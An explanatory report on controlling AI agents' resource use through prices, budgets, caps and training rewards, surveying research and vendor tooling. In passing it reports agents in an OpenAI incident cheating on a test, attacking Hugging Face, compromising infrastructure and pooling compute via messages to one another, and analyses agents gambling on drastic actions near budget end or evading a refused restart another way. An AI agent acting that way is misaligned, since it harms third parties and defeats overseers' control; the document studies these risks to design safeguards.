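A company can combine a price with a hard limit, for example by charging for cluster time up to 80% load and refusing new jobs above 95%. Weitzman set aside schedules of this kind because they are costly to draw up and hard for people to follow, but a cluster's scheduling software can apply one automatically.

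Weitzman also noted that setting quantities works better than setting prices when many activities have to fit together. If a factory runs short of one type of ball bearing, the machines and materials meant to go with it stand idle. If ten agents are building parts of one program and the one building the shared database stops early because its tokens have become expensive, the other nine may be unable to finish. Reserving a fixed number of tokens for the database is probably safer than letting its agent respond to a price.

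### When a limit holds only on average

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to include a limit. A *Markov decision process* describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost *c* for each action and a limit on the expected total:

maximise E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], subject to E[Σ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *B*

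Training can turn this limit into a price. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, do this for the length of a model's answers. The model first learns for one step with the current price λ. The program then compares the average length *L̄* of the latest batch of answers with the budget and updates the price:

λ ← λ + η(*L̄*/*B* − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

The number η sets how fast the price moves. If the budget is 2,000 tokens, the answers average 3,000 and η is 0.01, the price rises by 0.005. If the answers average less than the budget, the price falls, and if it reaches zero, the model is trained on correctness alone. The designer therefore chooses a budget, and the price is set during training, much as the company could find a price for machine-hours by raising it whenever a queue formed.

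The limit applies to an expected total, so a single run can exceed it. This is deliberate in LACONIC, since hard questions need more tokens than easy ones. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the trained model averaged 1,556 tokens on a general set of maths problems and 3,976 on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The average from training also doesn't always hold on new questions. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model averaged 1,643 across four maths tests.

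An average limit can be useless for a resource with a fixed capacity. The company in the earlier example has ten machine-hours a day and three all-or-nothing jobs: one six-hour job worth $66 and two five-hour jobs worth $50 each. Running the two five-hour jobs every day is worth $100 a day. If the limit applied only to the average, the company could do better by running the six-hour job alone on three days out of five and all three jobs on the other two. That plan averages ten hours and $106 a day, but on two of the five days it needs sixteen hours, and the cluster has only ten.

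### Charging for length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to follow a token budget written into each question. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to about 40,000 maths problems, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. For a target of *n* tokens and an answer of length *L*, the reward was

*r* = 1[correct] − 0.0003 |*n* − *L*|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore cost 0.3.

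Even after training, a written budget is a weak guarantee of any single answer's length. The model's average length on maths tests came within about 3% of the target, but long and short answers cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error for individual answers was 18%. The average error was 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge questions, neither of which were part of the training.

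This reward also trains the model to use its whole budget. If the model has the answer after 500 tokens and the target is 2,000, writing another 1,500 raises its reward by 0.45. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the target as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the target length, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, while a wrong answer earns nothing. L1-Max often scored higher than the first version, with as few as half the tokens.

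Other designers have kept a penalty for using too little. *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalises answers that fall short of the budget, though less than those that exceed it. This makes sense if the extra thinking improves the answer and the tokens would otherwise go to waste, but it teaches a model to use up its budget, which is the wrong habit for resources that other people could use. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean model with both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards in turn. About 300 training steps taught the model to hit an exact length, and about 100 more taught it to use less where it could.

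A sudden cut-off does much more harm if the model hasn't learned to plan for it. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, an earlier method that stopped the model's reasoning at the limit. Training the model under a cut-off works better than imposing one only afterwards. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, which cuts off and penalises answers that exceed a strict limit during training, so that the model learns to finish in time.

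Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the same small model, averaging its results over four maths tests.

| Training method | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| Reward for correctness only | 3,484 | 48.4% |
| Fixed penalty on length | 3,277 | 47.2% |
| Strict limit (ThinkPrune) | 2,819 | 49.7% |
| Adjusting price (LACONIC) | 2,462 | 50.3% |

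The adjusting price performed best among the trained versions, but the strict limit came close. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of a price from that of a limit, because LACONIC's training also capped answers at about 4,000 tokens. Such a cap probably explains why the model's answers became a third shorter even when the reward counted only correctness.

A badly designed price can make a model's answers too short to be useful. Liu and colleagues first tried a penalty of λ(*L* − *B*)/*B*, which becomes a bonus when an answer is under budget and grows as the answer shrinks. Early in training, the model's answers became extremely short and useless. They replaced this with a penalty of zero up to the budget and λ(*L* − *B*)/*B* above it. The drawback is that, like an ordinary limit, the new penalty doesn't reward the model for saving tokens below the budget.

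The price λ also needs an upper bound. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ = 2, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens scores 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, while a wrong answer of ten tokens scores 0. The model would learn to give up on problems that need long answers. Liu and colleagues show that keeping λ at or below *B*/(*L*max − *B*), where *B* is the budget and *L*max is the maximum answer length, prevents this. If answers can't exceed 4,000 tokens, the bound in this example is 1, and at λ = 1 the long correct answer scores 0.25. However, if the tokens really were worth that much elsewhere, giving up would be the right choice, because the principal would be better off without the answer.

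### Charging for tool calls

Tool calls are closer to the resources in the repair example, since they can occupy other people's machines. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, trained models that could search the web or run code. Their reward multiplies the score for correctness by a factor that is highest when the model uses the fewest calls needed for a correct answer. If a wrong answer scores zero, multiplying leaves it at zero, so the model can't gain by skipping the work. Wang and colleagues reported up to 73.1% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy.

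They also reported up to 229.4% higher "tool productivity", which a later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, defines as correct answers divided by tool calls. This measure can rise while the model gets worse at its task. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0% while productivity rose by 80%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one question, but a company that judged its agents by productivity wouldn't have noticed a larger drop either.

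Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, argue that a flat penalty strong enough to stop needless calls on easy questions also discourages necessary ones on hard questions. They penalize calls only when the answer is correct and the model gets the question right more than 20% of the time. Compared with training that rewarded correctness alone, this reduced calls by 97.6% on simple school maths and by 28.2% on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose on both. On another competition, AMC 2023, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

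Charging more on easy questions seems to conflict with the rule that a resource should have the same price everywhere, because a tool call costs the principal the same amount whether the question is easy or hard. The way training scores answers partly explains the higher charge. The program samples several answers to one question, then scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

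Suppose three of four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other is wrong and earns 0. The wrong answer gets a training signal of −1.73. Now suppose all four are correct, but three earn 0.99 after a small charge for tool use and the fourth earns 0.98 because it used one more call. The fourth answer also gets −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the 0.01 price of an extra call count as much against an answer as being wrong.

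Fang and Sun prevent this by limiting the tool penalty relative to the correctness signal. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a length penalty that similarly falls as questions get harder. These adjustments may be sensible in training, but they aren't evidence that a company dividing a real budget should set a lower price on tokens or tool calls for hard tasks.

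Another approach avoids choosing a price during training. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) scores success and tool use separately and looks for policies that no other policy beats on both. In the repair example, three checks and four checks would both qualify, since four give a better chance of success and three involve less tool use. Someone still has to choose between them, and that choice implies a price.

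A charge can also move spending to something the objective doesn't count. If the objective charges the repair agent $1 for a test run and nothing for tokens, the agent may use $2 worth of tokens to reach the same confidence by reasoning. Its score improves, but the company is $1 worse off. This didn't happen in *ToolSciVer* (2026), where a model checked scientific claims against charts and other evidence. Adding a charge for tool use reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and answers also became about half as long. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one model and one type of task.

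The unit that the objective counts also matters. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for tool calls above an allowance, and it counts individual calls instead of steps because a model can make several calls in one step. A model could avoid a charge on steps by making fifty calls at once. In OpenAI's July incident, agents working on separate problems left messages for one another and pooled their computing power across runs. Nothing suggests that a resource charge caused this, but a budget for each run wouldn't have counted the help that an agent received from the others.

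### The last of the budget

A limit creates a last action, and an agent may behave differently as that action approaches. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards and that must stop when it reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, so it treats all losses above that amount as the same.

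Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If satisfaction reaches zero, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
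| Extreme answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But with 10 points left and one round to go, the assistant counts losses of 20 and 100 as losses of 10, so it chooses the extreme answer. With many rounds left, an assistant with a low budget becomes cautious and asks for more detail, because it could otherwise lose the later rounds. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer. The assistant's choice therefore depends on its remaining budget and how many rounds are left.

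A token or money budget works a little differently, since the agent usually can't earn more, but it can have a similar effect. Suppose the repair agent can try a careful patch, which works 40% of the time and does no harm if it fails, or a drastic change to the system's settings, which works 50% of the time but locks everybody out and ends the run 10% of the time. With three attempts left, the agent does better to start with the careful patch, which gives it an 82% chance of eventual success, compared with 78% if it starts with the drastic change. With one attempt left, the drastic change is better for its score, because the run is about to end anyway and a lockout counts the same as any other failure, even though it might cost the company $5,000.

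A price alone wouldn't cause this last attempt, but the 5 pm deadline still would. At 4:59, an agent with plenty of budget left could behave as if it had almost none.

Making the bad outcome worse doesn't necessarily help. In the assistant example, changing −100 to −1,000 doesn't change the agent's choice, because it still expects to lose only its last 10 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead suggest raising the reward for an action that can't lead to the bad outcome. Asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points instead of 1. They also suggest making the agent plan over a longer horizon, so that it has more future rewards to lose by taking a risky action.

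These results describe ideal agents that know all the relevant probabilities and have a single resource. They show that an agent with a sensible reward can have a reason to gamble near the end of its budget, but not how often current language models do so.

### Rewards for stopping

Stopping safely can't lead to a lockout, so rewarding it follows the same advice. Suppose the repair agent earned 0.55 for stopping and explaining what it had tried. With one attempt left, it would stop, because the drastic change offers only 0.5. With two or more left, it would do better to try the careful patch first. But by stopping on the last attempt, it also gives up the careful patch's harmless 40% chance of fixing the program. Any stopping reward large enough to prevent the drastic change has this effect.

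OpenAI is expanding its use of such rewards after the July incident. Its August account says agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The company is extending the coverage of graders that judge how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for correctly recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping when necessary.

The account gives no figure for how much these graders change behaviour. It reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and scaffold of the ordinary ChatGPT product, but this is evidence for a different remedy. OpenAI also says it is already incorporating many advances from its wider alignment work into its next models, so it may be hard to isolate the graders' effect later.

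The reward for reporting a broken task is hard to set because an agent often can't tell whether a task is broken. Suppose it earns 1 for solving a task and 1 for correctly reporting that it is broken, and that it solves half of the sound tasks it attempts. It should stop and report the task whenever it thinks the chance that the task is broken is more than one in three, so it will abandon many sound tasks. If a correct report earns only 0.25, it should keep trying until that chance exceeds two in three. Lowering the reward therefore makes the agent abandon fewer sound tasks but waste more attempts on broken ones, and the designer has to balance the two.

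Grading also requires knowing which tasks are broken. This is easy when the designer creates the broken tasks. *Synthesize and Reward* includes requests for which the right response is to call no tool, and gives full reward for making no calls. Knowing which tasks are broken is much harder for the 198 problems that OpenAI's models had never solved, and a reward for stopping on all of them would discourage an attempt that might have solved one.

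Agents also have to believe that they will do better by stopping. Many of OpenAI's agents cheated to find the answer the test asked for, but didn't stop until days later. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read the test's public code and concluded that the grader also checked whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

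## What limits do agent scaffolds set, and do agents work well within them?

Current agent software mostly controls resource use with budgets and caps rather than prices. A developer sets a limit in tokens, dollars, minutes or steps, and the scaffold either shows the agent how much is left or stops it at the limit. How well this works depends on details such as when the scaffold checks the total, whether helper agents share the same limit, and what happens when the limit is reached.

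### Budgets, caps and alerts

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance that the model can see but that nothing enforces. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation. The count covers the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text. It leaves out earlier parts of the conversation that the developer's program resends with each request. If the model writes 5,000 tokens in its first turn, then reads a 2,800-token result and writes 4,000 more, it has used 11,800 tokens, however often the program has resent the first turn.

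The countdown is meant to let the model finish gracefully, for example by summarising what it has found. The model may still exceed the budget if stopping halfway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. A budget that is far too small can make the model refuse the task, shrink it or stop early. Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure how much similar tasks use without a budget and to set the initial budget at the 99th percentile. A budget at that level would affect only the one task in a hundred that uses the most, so it limits runaway tasks but does little to reduce what ordinary ones use.

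A spending cap limits an agent from outside the model. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates one that Anthropic offers for a whole agent session. The platform adds up the list price of the model's tokens and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. An agent researching a software market with a 10-cent cap was paused after 11 tool calls, before it had written any of its report. It had spent 12 cents, because the platform checks the total between requests and lets the last one finish. The session kept its files and conversation, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at a total of $1.83.

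OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) shows how to avoid such overshoots by reserving money in advance. Before each request, the developer's program counts the input tokens and sets aside the most that the reply could cost. In the worked example, which uses invented prices, a customer-support task has a budget of 2 cents and each reply could cost up to 1.46 cents. The program allows the first reply, which costs 1 cent, but refuses a second because only 1 cent is left, even though another 1-cent reply would have fit. The method prevents overspending but leaves half the budget unused. That matters little for a support ticket, but more for a repair that needs just one more request to work.

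Two other products offer a choice of limits. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes limits on turns and dollars in a toolkit for building agents. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on dollars, tokens and working time for agents that run on Docker's software.

| Control | What it counts | Who receives the total | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's task budget | Tokens the model reads and writes | The model, as a countdown | Nothing stops the model |
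| Anthropic's session cap | List price of model tokens | The developer's program | The session pauses and can resume |
| Turn cap in Anthropic's toolkit | Rounds of tool use | The developer's program, at the end | The run ends with an error |
| Dollar cap in Anthropic's toolkit | Cost of the run, including helpers | The developer's program, at the end | The run ends with an error |
| Docker's budget | Dollars, tokens or working time | The user, on screen | The run stops until someone edits the settings |
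| OpenAI's example controller | Model tokens, at the highest possible cost | The developer's program | The program refuses the next request |

Developers have to turn these controls on. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or dollars by default, and Docker's runs have no budget unless someone sets one. A session on Anthropic's platform that starts without a cap can't be given one later, so the developer has to anticipate the need for it.

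Docker checks its limits between turns, and its time limit does not interrupt a running tool. An agent can therefore overshoot by at most one turn, but that turn can use a lot of resources. For example, an agent with ten minutes left could start an hour-long test and finish 50 minutes over.

An alert is weaker than any cap. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a spend alert, which sends a notice but lets requests continue, and a hard limit, which makes the service refuse further requests. Even the hard limit takes a moment to act, so recorded spending can end slightly above it. An alert helps only if somebody reads it in time, and the accounting agent spent its $50,000 in under an hour.

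Users can also mistake a budget that only sends alerts for a limit that blocks requests. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly limit on OpenAI projects that rejected any further requests. An undated post on OpenAI's user forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage*, describes a monthly budget there that sent alerts but did not block requests.

Many companies don't cap what their agents spend. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies, of which 30% relied on built-in caps or throttling and 25% had built their own software to intercept runaway agents. Another quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which lowers the price of each call but doesn't limit the number of calls. The remaining 21% only looked at records afterwards, though with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from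 13% to 29%. Large companies did only a little better than small ones.

### Balances that refill themselves

A prepaid balance that refills automatically has no upper limit, even though it looks like a cap. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with an AI agent had cost him $1,000. He paid for the agent from a prepaid balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

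The agent could never spend more than the balance held, but charges to Jenkins's card kept refilling it. This arrangement limited the size of each charge but not the total. Many of his staff had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, while he had no limit. He attributed some of the waste to the agent's mistakes and some to conversations that drifted away from what he wanted, so this wasn't simply an agent running unattended. If an agent had got stuck in a loop as expensive as the accounting agent's, his card could have been charged fifty times in an hour under the same arrangement.

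Ordinary caps also refill, but more slowly. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service for the rest of the budget period, then lifts and resets the total to zero. If an agent stuck in a loop reaches a monthly cap on the 20th and nobody fixes the loop, the agent can start spending again on the 1st.

Docker's budget covers a whole session and doesn't reset with each message, but each new session gets a new budget. If a company runs an agent every night in a new session with a $5 cap, the agent can spend $150 in a 30-day month without exceeding the cap. Avilla presents the session cap as an addition to a company's account-wide limits, and a nightly job needs both.

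### Do helper agents share the limit?

An agent that can start helpers could multiply its budget if each helper received its own. With a 50-cent cap for every agent, ten helpers could spend $5. Docker therefore makes all agents that use the same named budget share one spending limit. Both of Anthropic's dollar caps count what helpers spend. When a run reaches the cap in Anthropic's toolkit, the software blocks new helpers and stops any still working in the background.

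OpenAI's controller prevents two requests in the same program from reserving the same money, but developers who spread the work over several machines have to build a shared record themselves. AWS also leaves it to developers to pass a parent agent's remaining budget to its helpers. One suggested method is to write the amount into the helper's instructions, but the helper can still overspend unless the software also enforces the limit.

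A shared budget creates the opposite risk, that one helper spends it all before the others finish. Docker lets developers set up separate budgets, so a company could reserve money for the agent that builds the shared database. But the whole run stops when any budget runs out, so a research helper that used up its own budget would stop the database work even if the database agent had spent nothing.

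### Approval by a person

A person can catch harmful actions that use almost no tokens. In its default mode, Anthropic's toolkit requests permission before an agent uses any tool the developer hasn't approved in advance. If the developer hasn't provided a way to answer the request, the toolkit blocks the tool. Another mode leaves the decision to a second model, and another skips nearly all checks. Anthropic reserves the latter for isolated environments where the agent can't affect anything important.

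After a refusal, the model receives a message and typically tries something else or reports that it can't continue. Trying something else is fine if the person objected to the method. But if the developer refuses a cluster restart because other teams have jobs running, it would be just as bad for the repair agent to clear the cluster another way. The agent therefore needs to know why it was refused.

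These permissions depend on the type of action, not on how often the agent takes it. For example, a developer can approve every command that begins with "npm", a common tool for installing software packages, no matter how many times the agent runs it. Rules like this would not prevent the kind of overload that brought down OpenAI's internal package service in July, since each request looked harmless by itself. One of the toolkit's modes also automatically approves moving and copying files, either of which can overwrite the only copy of something.

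### Does it help to show an agent its balance?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested Budget Tracker, which adds a short note after each tool response with the number of calls the agent has used and how many it has left. The agents answered hard research questions by searching the web and opening pages, and could use each tool up to 100 times. Across three models and three sets of questions, the note raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but it would be surprising for all nine to be positive by chance.

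The agents without the note underspent. With an allowance of 100 searches, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 on average, then stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. The note helped partly because it made the agent continue.

| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allowance per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
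| Without the note | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Without the note | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With the note | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues report a cost saving of 31% by comparing the last two rows. But at the same allowance of 10, the agent with the note cost about 31% *more* than the agent without it, because it made more calls, though it used them better. This is a good result if the principal had already set the calls aside for this question, but a worse one if another task needed them.

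BATS, a fuller system from the same paper, also uses the balance to plan and to check answers. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS tests it against each condition in the question, then decides whether to accept it, continue the same line of search or try another approach with the calls that remain. Accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 24.6% on the question set in the table. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass the checks reached 18.7%, so about half of the improvement came from using the remaining budget for further attempts.

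### Do agents stay within a budget they can see?

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave each tool a price and each task a hard limit of 50 units. The 765 tasks came from an existing benchmark of tool use. For each task, the agent could choose among 20 tools, each priced at random between 5 and 50 units, so one poor choice could use up the whole budget. An answer counted as a failure if the agent exceeded the limit.

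| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Search that drops over-budget paths | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| BATS | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

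Even with every price and the running total in its prompt, GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its budget on 32.8% of tasks, often because it kept retrying failed calls. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, exceeded its budget on 12.4%. A helper given its budget as text could overspend about as often. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano are both small, and stronger models may keep to a written limit more reliably.

INTENT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, checks whether the agent can afford the rest of its plan before it pays for the next step. A separate model, which they trained on records of past tool use, simulates the plan as if every call worked. It also estimates the probability ρ that each real call will give the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps retrying a call that costs *c* until it works, the expected cost is *c*/ρ. INTENT allows the next call if the agent can afford that call by itself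 and

γ Σ *c*ₖ/ρₖ ≤ *B*

where *B* is the remaining budget and γ sets how cautious the check is.

Suppose a plan needs one call that costs 10 and works half the time, and another that costs 15 and works three-quarters of the time. The listed prices add up to 25, but with retries each call has an expected cost of 20, so the plan needs about 40. With 35 units left and γ = 1, INTENT blocks the first call and shows the agent the simulated plan so that it can look for a cheaper one. With γ = 0.8, the estimate falls to 32 and INTENT allows the call.

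A model that retries blindly pays for the same failure repeatedly, and INTENT counts the cost of those retries in advance. But the test favored choosing cheap tools, because prices were random and expensive tools were therefore no better on average. In a real market, a source of financial data may be cheap because it is out of date. INTENT also used about three times as many tokens as putting the prices in the prompt, and the budget didn't count tokens.

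### Spending the last calls on the best lead

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built the remaining budget into the way an agent searches for an answer. The agent keeps a tree of partly finished lines of reasoning. After each step, the same model acts as a critic and scores how much progress the step made. Li and colleagues had it score progress because language models tend to be overconfident when they rate their whole solution. If a line has value *V* and the agent has a fraction *r* of its budget left, the chance of working on that line next is proportional to

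*V*^(1/*r*)

When tools and tokens have run down by different amounts, *r* is the smaller fraction.

Suppose one line of reasoning has a value of 0.8 and another has 0.4. With the full budget, the agent works on the better line two-thirds of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the better line is 16 times as likely to be chosen, so the agent works on it 94% of the time. The agent therefore explores while it has enough budget to recover from mistakes, then concentrates on finishing. If it uses up its tool calls without an answer, the scaffold makes it answer from its best unfinished line.

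Li and colleagues tested two open models on four sets of questions that require several searches. With their method and 5 tool calls, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time. Taking a majority vote across separate attempts needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. In a test of the method's parts with a budget of 10 calls, majority voting scored 26.8%, a tree that chose branches at random 21.5%, a tree with the critic's scores 30.9%, and the full method, which adds the budget rule, 38.8%.

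Majority voting is a weak baseline when calls are limited, because it runs every attempt to the end, even the hopeless ones. Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with a single agent that was simply told its remaining budget. Their search also normally continues after finding an answer, until the budget is used up. On the easiest set of questions, accuracy stopped improving at 10 calls, but an agent with 20 would still have kept using them. The reduction in calls comes from the developer choosing a smaller budget, because the search gives the agent no reason to leave calls unused.

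### Can agents forecast what they will need?

An agent needs to know roughly how much the rest of a task will use before it can hand back its budget or ask for more in time. Lin and colleagues tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could estimate this for box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and the simulated warehouse. They first recorded each model working through a task with no budget. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed. The model could also declare that the task had become impossible. They used recordings because making forecasts during the task would itself have used tokens.

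If the true remaining cost is *R* and the range contains it, the forecast scores

1 − (upper end − lower end)/*R*

with a minimum of zero. A range that misses *R* scores zero. Suppose the agent really needs another 1,000 tokens. A forecast of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7. A forecast of 500 to 2,000 is also correct, but so wide that it scores nothing, and a forecast of 600 to 900 scores nothing because it is too low.

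Models that were good at the tasks weren't reliably good at forecasting their cost. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.8% and its predicted ranges contained the true cost 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1%, but its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. They give the same figure for more than one pair of measures. With at most 20 combinations of model and task, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the results for individual models are better evidence that the two skills differ.

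The more practical problem was that models flagged failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having the scaffold stop each run at the model's first verdict of "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures come from recorded runs, so nobody has yet shown that live agents would behave the same way.

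Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 40 of every 100 runs fail and each failed run costs $2. A rule that halves the cost of failures saves $40. If it also stops three runs that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $13. The rule may well be worthwhile for a routine search, but not for a $1,000 repair.

Training improved some of these judgements much more than others. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 25.5% of the time about whether a puzzle was still solvable. After training on worked examples, it was right about 90% of the time. Its ranges improved less, containing the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after a further round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed because the model either called every task impossible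 or gave answers in an invalid format.

The 47% applies only to the puzzles. Trained ranges reached 56.7% on research questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs, but 0% on software repairs, the task closest to what coding agents do. The skill also transferred poorly, as a model trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of its score.

A scaffold may not need the model to forecast every resource. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with a projection that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. If an agent has spent $3,000 in 4 of 12 turns, the projection is another $6,000. The models usually predicted how much storage they would occupy better than the projection did, especially early on, but the projection was often as good for dollars. A developer could add it to a scaffold in a line of code and compare it with the money left.

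### Benchmarks that count the cost

A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks an agent solves rewards any spending that raises that share. In the Budget Tracker experiment, giving the ordinary agent 100 calls per tool instead of 10 raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%. Over 1,000 questions, that is 23 more correct answers for another $47, or about $2 each. With 10 calls per tool, a correct answer cost about 50 cents on average. A ranking by accuracy puts the more expensive agent first, even for a user who values a correct answer at only $1.

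Researchers can correct for this by giving every method the same limits, as Li and colleagues did, or by treating an over-budget answer as wrong, as in the INTENT experiments. Both corrections work only for the resources they count. The comparison of BATS with other methods set equal limits on tool calls but left BATS's tokens unlimited. In the INTENT experiments, BATS used about four times as many tokens as an agent without cost information when both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and nearly six times as many on GPT-5 nano. On GPT-5 nano, BATS also solved fewer tasks than the simple search that drops over-budget paths.

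The Budget Tracker paper converts tokens and tool calls into cents and plots accuracy against the total. BATS still did better on this measure than repeated attempts with a majority vote. Readers can use the plot to weigh the cost against what a correct answer is worth to them. The total leaves out anything without a market price, such as the load that thousands of searches put on websites.

### What the counters leave out

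Most of these controls count what appears on the model supplier's bill. The session cap that Avilla demonstrates covers only model tokens. Under a $5 cap of that kind, the agent that scanned DN42 could still have run up a bill of thousands, because the machines it rented from Amazon would not have counted. OpenAI's controller also leaves out storage and separate charges for tools such as web search. A cap on the cloud account would limit spending on rented machines, but only for the services it covers. In Google Cloud's public preview, each cap applies to one service in one project and leaves everything else running.

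A long test on a shared cluster can use less of a task budget than reading a log file, because the budget counts only the command and the text it returns. Even a complete bill would leave out what other people lose, such as the jobs other teams were running when the agent restarted the cluster with one short command.

Software makers already have to decide how to handle costs they can't price. If a developer uses a model whose price Docker doesn't know, Docker counts its cost as zero and shows a warning. Anthropic refuses to start a capped session with such a model. The controls described here do neither for harm to other people, and they count other teams' time as zero.

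These counters can't check everything the developers' written rules ask for. A scaffold can enforce the time and cost limits that OpenAI's Model Spec suggests recording, but a running total can't show whether the agent has kept to the agreed sub-goals. A model also can't give third parties the weight that Anthropic's constitution asks for if it doesn't know that their jobs are running, so the scaffold would have to supply that information.

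A scaffold can count an outside resource once somebody has chosen a unit for it, such as the item-weeks in the warehouse experiment. Anthropic's toolkit also lets developers run a check before any tool call and block the call if the check fails. A company could use this to look at the cluster's job list before every restart and block the restart if another team has work in progress. The check would count the jobs but would not measure their value, and somebody would have to think to add it before an agent tried a restart.
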